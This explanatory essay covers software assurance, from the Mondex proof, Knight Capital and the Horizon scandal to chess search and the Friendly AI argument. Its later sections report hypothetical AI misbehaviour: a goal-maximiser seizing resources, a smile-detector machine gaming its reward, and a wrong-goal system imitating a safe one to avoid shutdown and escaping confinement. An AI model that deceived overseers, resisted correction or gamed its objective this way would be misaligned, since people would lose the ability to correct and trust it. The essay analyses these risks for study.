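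A thief might also record the payment message and replay it to Ben's card, hoping to add another £3. This fails because every message includes a transaction number from each card, and a card's number goes up with each new transaction. Ben's card ignores a payment that doesn't match the transaction it is waiting for.

### Proof by induction

Stepney and colleagues used induction, so they didn't have to work through every possible interruption and trick. They showed that a property holds at the start, and that if it holds before any single operation, it also holds afterwards. It must then hold after one operation, then after two, and so on for any number of operations in any order. Mathematicians call such a property an invariant. The amount of work depends on the number of operations, which is 12 in one later version of Mondex, and not on the number of sequences.

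The proof begins with a simplified model in which a whole transfer is a single step. If a transfer of £v succeeds, one balance falls by v and the other rises by v, so B and L stay the same. If the money goes missing, B falls by v and L rises by v, so B + L stays the same. The transfer can also do nothing, which leaves both B and L unchanged.

Most of the work was in showing that the actual exchange of messages always has the same result as one of these steps. For example, when Ben's purse adds £3, it creates money unless Anna's purse has already deducted £3, and Ben's purse cannot check Anna's balance. The proof therefore needs another invariant: if a payment message exists and the receiving purse is still waiting for it, the paying purse has already deducted the money. Every operation has to preserve this invariant too, and proving that requires further invariants. The published version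 lists 16 such conditions.

The proof also had to account for timing. In the simplified model, a transfer succeeds or fails at once, but in the real exchange the outcome is still open when Anna's purse deducts the £3, because Ben may still remove his card. The standard proof rules couldn't handle this difference, so the team derived new ones in an 80-page document and then completed the proof by hand in more than 200 pages.

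While doing so, they found a small flaw in one of the minor protocols and described how it could compromise the card's security. The bank's team changed the design. Mondex became the first product to reach Level E6, the highest level of ITSEC, a European security standard. Woodcock and colleagues date this to 1997 in one place and 1999 in another. They also write that nobody found errors in any part of the system where they had applied formal methods, though they were reporting on their own project.

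### What computers found in the proof

In 2006, eight research groups used computers to check the published version of Mondex. The Verified Software Repository's *GC6* summarises their results, which include a faulty argument in one proof, an undocumented assumption, and four properties missing from the model that linked the simplified transfer to the real one.

Haneberg, Schellhorn and colleagues completed their check in about one person-month and found a small error even in the general theory behind the proof (*Verification of Mondex electronic purses with KIV*, 2008). One condition missing from the original was that a purse waiting for a payment must be the recipient named in its stored details. One step of the proof fails without this condition, even though it seems too obvious to write down. Once they added the missing conditions, the proof succeeded without any change to how the purses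 exchange money.

The errors were therefore in the argument that the purse was safe, and the purse itself seems to have been sound. But independent evaluators had checked the original documents line by line, so careful human reading is not enough to guarantee that a long proof is correct. One of the 2006 groups estimated that a tool already available in the 1990s could have checked this proof with about 10% more effort.

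Checking a proof by computer doesn't remove its assumptions. In the Mondex model, transaction numbers can grow without limit, but a real card has limited space for them. The team argued informally that a card would wear out before it ran out of numbers. The proof also assumes that thieves can't forge a payment message, which depends on the card's cryptography. Level E6 required a proof only for the design. The developers used ordinary methods and a great deal of testing to get from the design to the code.

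Within those assumptions, the proof gives a stronger guarantee than the calculations for bridges and nuclear weapons, which leave out sabotage. A thief can interrupt transfers and replay messages in any order, and the totals will still be right. The guarantee doesn't cover actions missing from the model, which is a serious limitation for a machine that can invent new ones.

Mondex also had an unusually clear specification. The evaluators had little trouble judging that its requirements were right, because a payment obviously shouldn't create money.

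### Knight Capital: the wrong code on one server

A proof applies to a particular program, and a company may be running a different one without knowing it. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of unintended trading, because one of its servers still had old code. The main account is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Under the order, Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

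Knight's order router took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. It had once used a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

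In July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth started Power Peg. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, but this started Power Peg on those too. The 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order.

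Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Even a flawless proof of the new code would not have prevented the loss, because it would have applied only to the servers that had the code. A much simpler safeguard could have limited the damage. The router should never trade more shares for a customer than the customer ordered, and a separate program can check this while the router is running, whatever code is on the server. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It also found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

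### Horizon: when a court trusts the accounts

Knight's error was obvious within an hour, and Knight paid for most of it. In the UK, errors in Horizon, the accounting system Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, went uncorrected for years, and the subpostmasters who ran its branches suffered for them. When Horizon showed that money was missing from a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster. Courts convicted hundreds of people of financial crimes over shortfalls that Horizon's errors had caused, as Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* recounts.

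The first volume of the public inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to victims and their compensation, and leaves the question of blame for later. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held responsible for small sums and others who went to prison. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, about 1,000 people were convicted over the period the inquiry examined, and the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, saw "a real possibility" that 13 suicides were connected to Horizon. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* reports that by early 2026 the government had quashed 611 convictions under a special law and claimants had received about £1.44 billion.

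In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams attributes all this to "misplaced reliance upon the dependability and accuracy of Horizon". The courts in effect assumed that Horizon had a property like the one the Mondex team had proved, so that money missing from the accounts must really have gone somewhere. Horizon didn't have that property, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports Williams's finding that managers at both organisations knew of flaws but maintained a fiction that the data was accurate.

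Even if the software had an excellent record, that would have been poor evidence against any one subpostmaster. In a network of 10,000 branches, a system that gets a branch's monthly accounts right 99.99% of the time would still produce about one false shortfall a month, or 192 over 16 years. If five subpostmasters a month were stealing, one in six of the people under suspicion would be innocent. A prosecutor sees only the branches with shortfalls, and the system's errors are concentrated there.

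### A mortgage model with no rule to read

Programmers wrote the rules in Power Peg and Horizon, so an investigator could in principle read the code and find the mistake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank where this is no longer possible. The bank uses a machine-learning system to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that the system can't discriminate by race because it never sees an applicant's race. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily, and when ten real applicants with apparently equal qualifications apply, the system accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

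One possible explanation is that the system uses addresses and treats people who were born in or used to live in poor areas as worse risks. Suppose that 80% of black applicants and 20% of white applicants come from such areas, and that the system approves 30% of applicants from those areas and 70% of the rest. It will then approve 38% of black applicants and 62% of white applicants, even though it has no information about race.

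The bank had a written rule that race must not be an input, and its system obeyed it. The rule was wrong because it didn't prevent the unequal treatment it was meant to prevent. With some learned models, such as decision trees, an auditor might be able to follow the steps and discover the role of the address. With a complicated neural network, Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, the system is judging people by race.

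The bank could instead write a better rule, for example that equally qualified applicants must have equal chances of approval, and test the system's decisions against it. The ten applicants are a small test of this kind, which is enough to raise a serious suspicion even though nobody can explain the decisions. But the bank needs a panel of people to judge who is equally qualified, and a good result would cover only the kinds of applicant the bank thought to include.

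## A chess program: unpredictable moves and a predictable result

Unlike the learned mortgage model, a chess program may contain only rules that its programmers wrote, but it can still surprise them while following those rules. They may have no idea which move it will play next and still be nearly sure that it will win.

### How a program finds a move

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, chose its moves by searching a game tree. The tree starts from the position on the board and branches at every legal move, then at every legal reply, and so on. A tic-tac-toe program can follow every branch to the end of the game, but chess has far too many branches. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side leads to 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion.

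A chess program stops searching at some depth and scores the positions it has reached. Its scoring formula, the evaluation function, usually adds up features of the position, each multiplied by a weight. A very simple one might add White's lead in material, counted in pawns, to 0.1 times White's lead in legal moves. If White is a pawn ahead but has 8 fewer legal moves than Black, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which slightly favours White.

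The program then works back up the tree. It assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only as much as its worst outcome. White plays the move whose worst outcome is best. Suppose that White has three moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Score White can count on |
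|---|---|---|---|
| A: capture a pawn | +1 | −4 | −4 |
| B: retreat a rook | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| C: offer a pawn | −1 | not examined | −1 at most |

The program plays B. Capturing the pawn looks good until the program considers Black's second reply, which wins a rook. The program can skip the second reply to C, because the first already limits White to −1, and B guarantees 0. This shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, never makes the program choose a worse move. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to score only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions.

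Now suppose the program searches one move deeper, to include White's next move, and the values of A and B stay the same. If Black takes the pawn that C offers, White can win a rook and reach a score of +4; otherwise, White can reach +2. C is now worth +2, so the program offers a pawn it would have kept after a shallower search. The sacrifice follows from the scoring formula and the rule for working back up the tree, both written by the programmer, without any explicit instruction to sacrifice pawns.

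Deep Blue searched well over 100 million positions a second. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success partly to a chip built for chess search, many processors working in parallel, a complex evaluation function, and search extensions, which follow some lines of play further than others. The designers didn't need to be strong players. Hsu writes in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* that he knew "close to nothing" about the game.

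*Computer Chess and Search*, a survey of the field, cites the convincing playoff win of an earlier program, Belle, as perhaps the best evidence yet that searching deeper more than compensates for knowing less about chess. Another program, Cray Blitz, originally saved time by discarding moves that looked poor at first sight, which was often not worth the risk. Its programmers dropped this shortcut once they had a faster computer, and it won the 1983 world computer championship. People also discard such moves, so a program that examines them will sometimes find a strong move that its programmers would have dismissed.

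### Wiener and Samuel

In 1960 *Science* published an argument over whether a machine can surpass its maker. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main evidence was checkers programs that learned.

Simple programs of the time scored positions with fixed weights, while a learning program periodically reviewed its past games to find the weights that would best have matched the wins and losses. In the chess example above, the program might find that freedom to move matters more than the programmer thought. If its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.15, the same position scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the program starts to avoid a position it used to favor. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs were markedly better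 at checkers than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control over them.

Wiener worried mostly about time. He granted that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but thought they might do so only long after the machine had finished its task. If a bottle factory's program aims at maximum productivity, unsold bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought that learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to train them. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

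Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* counts among the earliest successes of AI. He replied in *Science* that September, and Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of his argument. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or hold that human will is an illusion.

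Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Samuel thought people who shared those fears were blaming the computer for human failings.

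The two men hardly disagreed about how the machine worked. Samuel was right that a checkers program gets its goal from its programmer and reaches every move by the programmer's rules. The pawn sacrifice in the small tree is an example of what he called a subsidiary intention, because it followed from the programmer's request for a high score. But Samuel's account still allows for many surprises. He intended his program to win, but he can't have foreseen every move it used to beat him, or he would have defended against them.

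His reply also doesn't address Wiener's worst cases. The bottle factory and the war machine have no will, and both do exactly what their programs specify. The harm comes from a badly chosen instruction that nobody corrects in time. Knight Capital's losses later showed that a program needs little intelligence to cause this kind of harm.

Wiener went too far when he inferred that programmers had lost control of a program because it could beat them at checkers. They could still switch it off, and nothing outside the game depended on its moves. Samuel's verdict in 1981 was fair for the computers of the previous 20 years, few of which combined learning with fast, irreversible action. It was weaker as a forecast because he based it on where a machine's goals come from, which doesn't limit how much damage the machine can do in pursuing them.

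### Why nobody can predict every move

This kind of surprise is an example of Vinge's principle, the general rule that a less capable agent can't predict a more capable one's exact moves. *Vinge's Principle*, on the reference site Arbital, argues for the rule using Deep Blue. If you could always tell where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it does by making the move it would make in your position. Anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must therefore sometimes fail to predict its moves.

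Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why the programmers couldn't make the program's moves predictable by writing them down beforehand. The list would have had to cover an unmanageable number of positions. Even with a complete list, the program could only have played the moves that the programmers thought best, and those moves would not have been good enough to beat Kasparov.

The argument shows only that some predictions must fail, and most may succeed. If a player's only sensible move is to recapture a queen, any club member can predict it. But someone who predicts each move with 90% accuracy has only about a 1.5% chance of getting 40 in a row right, and the moves they miss may be the ones that win the game. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes this pattern in AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess without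 studying human games. Experts can understand most of its moves, at least well enough to explain why each was a leading candidate. Few moves baffle them, and many of those make sense after the experts play out a few variations.

Unpredictability also does not prove skill. A program that picks legal moves at random is harder to predict than Deep Blue, but it will lose to almost anyone. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a program can surprise people while being less competent than they are, by searching options that they find hard to examine. The principle also does not apply to games simple enough for people to learn to play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, even a perfect program can only draw against someone who has learned to do this.

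A reader's comment on Arbital's page objects that a person could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through all of its computations on paper. This is possible in principle, but at 100 million positions a second, Deep Blue would search 18 billion positions in three minutes. A person who evaluated one position a second, without sleeping, would need about 570 years to cover them.

Even an immortal working with a pencil would be running the program rather than foreseeing its move, and would reach the move only at the end of the calculation, as Deep Blue does. To foresee the move, they would need a shorter way to reach it, and a player with a reliable shorter way would be at least as strong as Deep Blue. The reader suggests that the principle may therefore hold for chess computers only under time constraints. That seems right, but it's a small concession, since championship chess and most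 important decisions have time limits.

Engineers can still trace a program afterwards to reconstruct why it chose a move, though this is the late understanding that Wiener worried about. They can also run a second copy before a match to see what it would play, but only in the positions they think of trying.

### Why the result becomes more certain

As a chess program improves, its next move becomes harder for people to predict, but the result of the game becomes easier. The rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo gives this second effect a number. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

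E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| Rating lead, d | Expected score, E |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

With a rating lead of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−400/400)), or about 0.91, so that player should score about 91 points in 100 games. With a lead of 800 points, that rises to about 99. Making this forecast doesn't require understanding the moves, because ratings come from the results of past games. Trust here rests on a long record, and chess provides a good one because every game has the same rules and an undisputed result.

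Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that Deep Blue's programmers had justified confidence that its moves would tend to steer the game towards winning positions. This is a weaker claim than confidence that it would win, which would have required a large lead over Kasparov in playing strength. In 1997 the lead was small. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and Deep Blue won the rematch by only 3½ to 2½. By Elo's formula, that result, an average of 0.58 points per game, corresponds to a lead of only about 58 rating points.

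The lead is now much larger. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* rates AlphaZero at about 3,500 and a grandmaster at about 2,500, so the grandmaster would be expected to score 0.3 points in 100 games. However, the post argues that the same grandmaster would reliably win if AlphaZero started without its queen. A pawn is worth roughly 200 rating points, so the author estimates that losing a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating to about 1,500. This estimate is extrapolated from the value of a pawn, and the post cites no games played at those odds. Still, a rating measures strength from an equal start, and a large enough handicap can cancel a lead in skill.

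A predictable result also requires a game that skill can decide. AI Impacts, a group that studies the progress of AI, contrasts chess with pinball, its example of a task too difficult for any intelligent being to do well. In such a task, replacing a good player with a far more intelligent one would do little to make the result more certain.

### Does unpredictable mean unsafe?

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the chess argument to every system smarter than people. He claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what such a system will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter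 than any person, so he concludes that no person could make such predictions.

As with Deep Blue, this shows that people will fail to predict some decisions, but not how many or whether those are the dangerous ones. A superintelligence asked to add two and two will presumably answer four. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that statistical predictions can still beat chance, and that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between, just as they predict physical processes without following each atom. He also expects all sufficiently intelligent systems to converge on the same instrumental goals, which is itself a fairly specific prediction about future systems.

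He draws a much stronger conclusion, that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow from the proof, because a system can make unpredictable choices that are all harmless. A chess program is one example, and a robot vacuum cleaner comes close. People can also prove something about all of a system's actions without predicting each one, as the Mondex team did for payments.

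Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they have designed to make the proof possible.

If "100% safe" means that nothing can ever go wrong, the conclusion is true but not very informative, since no bridge meets that standard either. It is more useful to ask whether people can put a limit on the harm an unpredictable system might do. Vinge's principle doesn't settle this, because that limit depends on what the system can affect as well as on how clever it is.

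### An exact goal and a closed board

A large rating lead makes the result of a chess game predictable only while two conditions hold. One is that people know exactly what the program is supposed to achieve. The rules define checkmate, so nobody can dispute whether a given position is checkmate. The program's evaluation function is only a proxy for that goal. If it gave pawns too much weight, the program would lose games by grabbing pawns, but its programmers would see this in the results and could adjust the weights, because the rules settle who won.

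The other condition is that the program can affect only the board. As Yudkowsky points out, a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do in the game, but knows that it won't knock over the board. Deep Blue searched only legal moves, so no amount of extra searching would have led it to bribe the arbiter.

He cautions that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated physical world. If a tic-tac-toe program could turn some of its transistors into a radio, it would have options outside the rules of the game. Bird and Layzell's oscillator did become a radio of sorts, but their algorithm tested its designs on real hardware, whereas Deep Blue searched a model that contained only a chessboard, its pieces and the rules.

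A general AI might meet neither condition, a difficulty the argument for Friendly AI is meant to address. Wiener's machine for nuclear war would meet neither. Its goal would come from the scoring rules of a war game, which may not match what the country wants, and its moves would be missile launches.

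## The Friendly AI argument: checking the goal when the actions cannot be foreseen

People can trust a chess program whose moves they can't foresee, because they know exactly what it should achieve and it can affect only the board. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask what could justify the same trust in an artificial general intelligence, a machine that can work in many fields, as people can. They compare specialized programs like Deep Blue, a chess program that couldn't even play checkers, to animals. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can build a dam, but neither can learn the other's skill, while a person can learn both by watching. They conclude that people would have to check what a general system is trying to do, since nobody could check everything it might do.

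### The argument in six steps

1. Engineers make an ordinary machine safe by picturing the events it will meet and preparing for each one.
2. A general system will meet situations that neither its designers nor its users pictured.
3. Its designers therefore can't write down the right action for every situation, and there may be no simple rule about actions that covers them all.
4. They have to specify good behaviour by its consequences, for example by requiring actions whose results do not harm people.
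5. They can build this requirement into a system only if the system predicts the consequences of its own actions.
6. Nobody can test the system in every situation, so people must verify what it is trying to do.

The engineers of a nuclear reactor picture valves and computers failing and the core getting hotter, and they design the plant so that none of these events becomes a catastrophe. The designer of a toaster pictures a slice of bread and what the heating element will do to it. If somebody puts a cloth in the toaster, the cloth may catch fire, because the designer never pictured one and the toaster has no way to predict what heat will do to it.

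The ways people get food show why a list of actions is inadequate for a general system. People plough fields, drive lorries and audit accounts in order to eat. No short description of these actions would cover them all, but they all result in people getting food. People even reached the Moon, although none of their ancestors had had to cope with a vacuum.

A short rule could limit the harm a system does, even if it can't describe all the good the system might do. Knight Capital's router needed only a rule against trading more shares than the customer had ordered. A general assistant could have a spending limit and no access to the company's payroll. Such limits work as long as the system can't find a way round them, so the third step is weaker for a system of modest ability than for one that can outwit its designers.

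Knowing a system's goal isn't enough to predict a good result. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport. You can predict that you will arrive without predicting a single turn, but you have to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight and plans well enough to get you there. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) accept this limit in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They think people may be able to guarantee what an agent is trying to do, given its knowledge, but not how its efforts will turn out. A perfectly Friendly AI in 1930 might have recommended chlorofluorocarbons for refrigerators, since nobody yet knew about their effect on the ozone layer.

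Even a safe system of this kind would lack predictability. Elsewhere in the same paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky want algorithms that take over social functions to be predictable to the people they govern. Judges follow precedent partly so that people can write contracts knowing how a court will enforce them. An AI that issued building permits might make excellent decisions and still leave builders unable to guess which plans it would approve.

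### Assurance and hope

Bostrom and Yudkowsky stress how odd their conclusion sounds by imagining an engineer who promises that his aeroplane's design is "very, very safe" but has no idea how it will fly, whether by flapping its wings, filling itself with helium or doing something he hasn't thought of. They admit that this would be awkward to tell the public, but they find it hard to see what other guarantee anyone could give for a general intelligence working on unforeseen problems.

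The promise would be absurd for a real aeroplane, because the main reason to think an aeroplane safe is knowing how it flies. The engineer of a general AI would need another reason to think it safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest inspecting the system's design, which might show that it searches for solutions people would call ethical, even if nobody could say which solution it would find. They want a check that an AI can pass only if it is safe. Without one, the engineer resembles an alchemist who is sure that the philosopher's stone will turn lead into gold but can't explain how.

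An ordinary test can fall far short of this. Suppose that 10 of every 100 designs are safe, and that a test passes all the safe ones and a fifth of the unsafe ones. Of the 28 designs that pass, 18 will be unsafe. If the test passed only one in a thousand of the unsafe designs, more than 99% of the designs that passed would be safe.

The procedure could reject many safe AI designs, provided it lets no unsafe ones through. Yudkowsky (2006) makes a similar point about bridges in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Civil engineers don't need to predict what an arbitrary structure will carry. They need one design that they can say will carry at least 30 tons, and it doesn't matter if it would carry 50. Engineers likewise choose chip designs they understand, so that they can build chips that multiply correctly.

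His chapter opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would knowingly press a button that caused a global catastrophe, but people might press it if they were confident that it did something else. To show how easily such confidence arises, he cites an experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. They told people about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth. When answering questions about stories involving Uncomp, people still tended to treat it as a person, with a person's limits.

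He also notes that two usual ways of estimating a danger don't work here. We have no records of past AI catastrophes to count, as we do of asteroid strikes, and no precise, well-confirmed theory puts an upper limit on the risk, as one sometimes does for a feared accident in physics. He adds that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly in itself, as long as you are aware that you don't know how.

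### Choosing the wrong goal and building the wrong machine

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had already described an ideal AI that would do the friendly thing even if every one of its programmers had misunderstood what that was. It would have to take account of what they intended, including any intention that it should outgrow their opinions.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom give a historical reason for wanting this. If the ancient Greeks had built such machines with their own values as the final goal, the machines might still be defending slavery. Muehlhauser and Bostrom mention a proposal to give the machine a method for working out what people would value if they knew more and were wiser. The proposal leaves open whose values the method starts from and how anyone would recognise the right answer.

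The 2008 chapter divides failures into two kinds. In a philosophical failure, the designers choose the wrong goal. In a technical failure, the machine they build doesn't pursue the goal they chose. These correspond roughly to failures of validation and verification.

The chapter's example of philosophical failure is a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, or any other political system he favours, because he expects it to make people happy. He should have made people's happiness the AI's goal, rather than his chosen means to it, because he may be wrong about what the system will do. An AI with happiness as its goal could learn that the system doesn't make people happy and change its plans, but an AI with the system as its goal would still try to bring it about.

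To illustrate technical failure, he tells a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on photographs of woods, half of them with camouflaged tanks. The network then classified 100 new photographs without a mistake. The chance of doing that by guessing is about one in 10³⁰, so the network had learned something. But the army found it useless, because it had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones. A thousand more photographs from the same two sets of days would not have exposed the error. In a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), which reuses material from the earlier chapter, he warns that the story may not be true, but says such failures do happen to real networks.

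### A machine that works for smiles

His main example of technical failure comes from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested that machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and gestures, and that designers could then build this into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. The essay *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Yudkowsky's reply, in which he asks whether such a machine, if powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

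Suppose the machine's detector gives 1 point for a smiling person and, by an oversight, 0.9 points for a small picture of a smiling face. The machine takes whichever actions have the highest expected total score.

| | Points for helping people | Points for making pictures | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the laboratory, with 50 volunteers and no way to make pictures | 50 | 0 | Helps people |
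| Later, with factories that can make a trillion pictures | 8 billion | 900 billion | Makes pictures |

The machine's goal and its rule for choosing are the same in both rows. In the laboratory, making people happy was the only way to score, so the machine did it, though that was never its goal. The developers could run the laboratory test as often as they liked and see only helpful behaviour.

A machine clever enough to run all those factories may be perfectly able to tell a picture from a person. But its choices depend on the detector's score, and no part of the machine checks that score against what the designers meant. The chapter warns against imagining that the designers give the AI its code to review and that the AI returns it if there is a mistake, because the code is the AI.

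Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. He had also already changed his proposal. In the 2004 version, people's expressions of agreement train the machine to recognise happiness, which then guides its actions. This would probably stop the machine from treating pictures of smiling faces as happiness, if somebody noticed the pictures early and objected. It also gives a powerful machine a reason to produce expressions of agreement, honestly or not.

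Even with a corrected detector, happiness might be the wrong goal. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a machine that maximises happiness by feeding electricity into the pleasure centres of people's brains. The machine would do exactly what its designers specified, so the failure would be a philosophical one, in their choice of goal.

### Why the authors expected a mistake to be costly

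The Friendly AI argument includes three reasons to expect a machine with a silly goal to be worse than useless. They concern what the machine would do to reach its goal, how fast it could improve and whether people could correct it.

Proponents of Friendly AI expected a capable machine to seek resources as an instrumental goal. MIRI's technical research agenda (2014) points out that this doesn't require a human lust for power. Muehlhauser and Bostrom give the example of a superintelligence that wants only to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. More computers would help, so it would take materials and energy that people need to live. It would also realise that people would object, and would see them as an obstacle without hating them.

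They also thought the machine might improve very fast. Muehlhauser and Bostrom describe a "computing overhang," in which hardware keeps getting cheaper while the right software proves hard to find, so that by the time someone finds it, there are enough computers to run a vast number of copies. An AI as good as people at designing AI could also improve itself, then use its greater ability to improve itself again.

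The 2008 chapter compares this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. If each improvement leads on average to k further improvements, the total from one initial improvement is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is 0.9994, the total comes to 1/(1 − k), or about 1,667, and the process dies out. If k is 1.0006, only 0.0012 higher, the total grows without limit.

But a k just above 1 doesn't show that the process will be fast. With k at 1.0006, the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,155 rounds. That takes 19 minutes if a round lasts a second, but 22 years if it lasts a week. k may also change, and Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledge that returns may diminish as an AI uses up the easiest improvements. They give reasons to expect a high speed, such as plentiful hardware, but they don't calculate it.

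Finally, Muehlhauser and Bostrom worry that people would get little chance to correct a mistake. To avoid being shut down, a system with the wrong goal might imitate a safe one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. They doubt that confining it, for instance by keeping it off the internet, would work for long, because human intelligence would be competing against superhuman intelligence. Even if people won, another team with a similar AI might be less careful. They recommend confinement only as an extra precaution during development.

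Much of the basic argument survives without these worries:

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Designers can't list the right actions in advance | The system will meet many unfamiliar situations |
| Fixed limits on its actions are not enough | It can find ways round them |
| People must check what it is trying to do | Tests cover too few situations |
| A wrong goal is dangerous and not merely useless | Instrumental goals, and enough ability to act on them |
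| People have only one chance to get the goal right | Rapid self-improvement, or a system that can hide its goal or resist correction |

A general system that never improved itself would still face situations its designers hadn't foreseen, and they would still want to know what its goal was. But they could find out gradually and correct the system as they went.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questions the claims about danger and timing. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he says it isn't clear that we should expect a single system to make a massive jump in ability. If progress is gradual, developers will probably see mild versions of a problem before extreme ones, while the systems are still too weak to do great damage.

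He also distrusts arguments that start from what most possible AIs would do. An aeroplane with 20 windows that can each be open or closed has over a million possible arrangements, and only one has every window closed. Aeroplanes still fly with their windows closed, because the people who build them choose the arrangement. Developers also choose which AIs to build and keep, and they prefer harmless ones. This is a good answer to anyone who treats all goals as equally likely. But developers can choose harmless designs only as reliably as they can recognise them. An aeroplane's builders can see an open window, while the smile machine's developers had no way of seeing its fault in the laboratory.

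### "Buy low, sell high"

In a reply printed with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen complains that the argument gives no practical help. He considers the advice to choose the right goal and make sure that the machine works outside the conditions of its tests unobjectionable, but compares it to the stockbroker's advice to "buy low, sell high". He is also unimpressed by the claim that programmers who want an AI to discover the orbits of the planets need to know only the mathematics of probability. He asks whether mathematics that is enough to discover orbits is also enough to discover how to be nice, and if not, why not.

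Allen also argues that engineers start from the machines they already have and refine them through cycles of testing, rather than starting from a target and calculating a design to hit it. He objects that the story about smiles skips to a superhumanly intelligent AI without explaining how it got there. The route matters to him because different kinds of machine are likely to fail in different ways. The risks might depend on whether a superhuman AI grew out of self-driving cars or military robots, and on whether it reasons explicitly.

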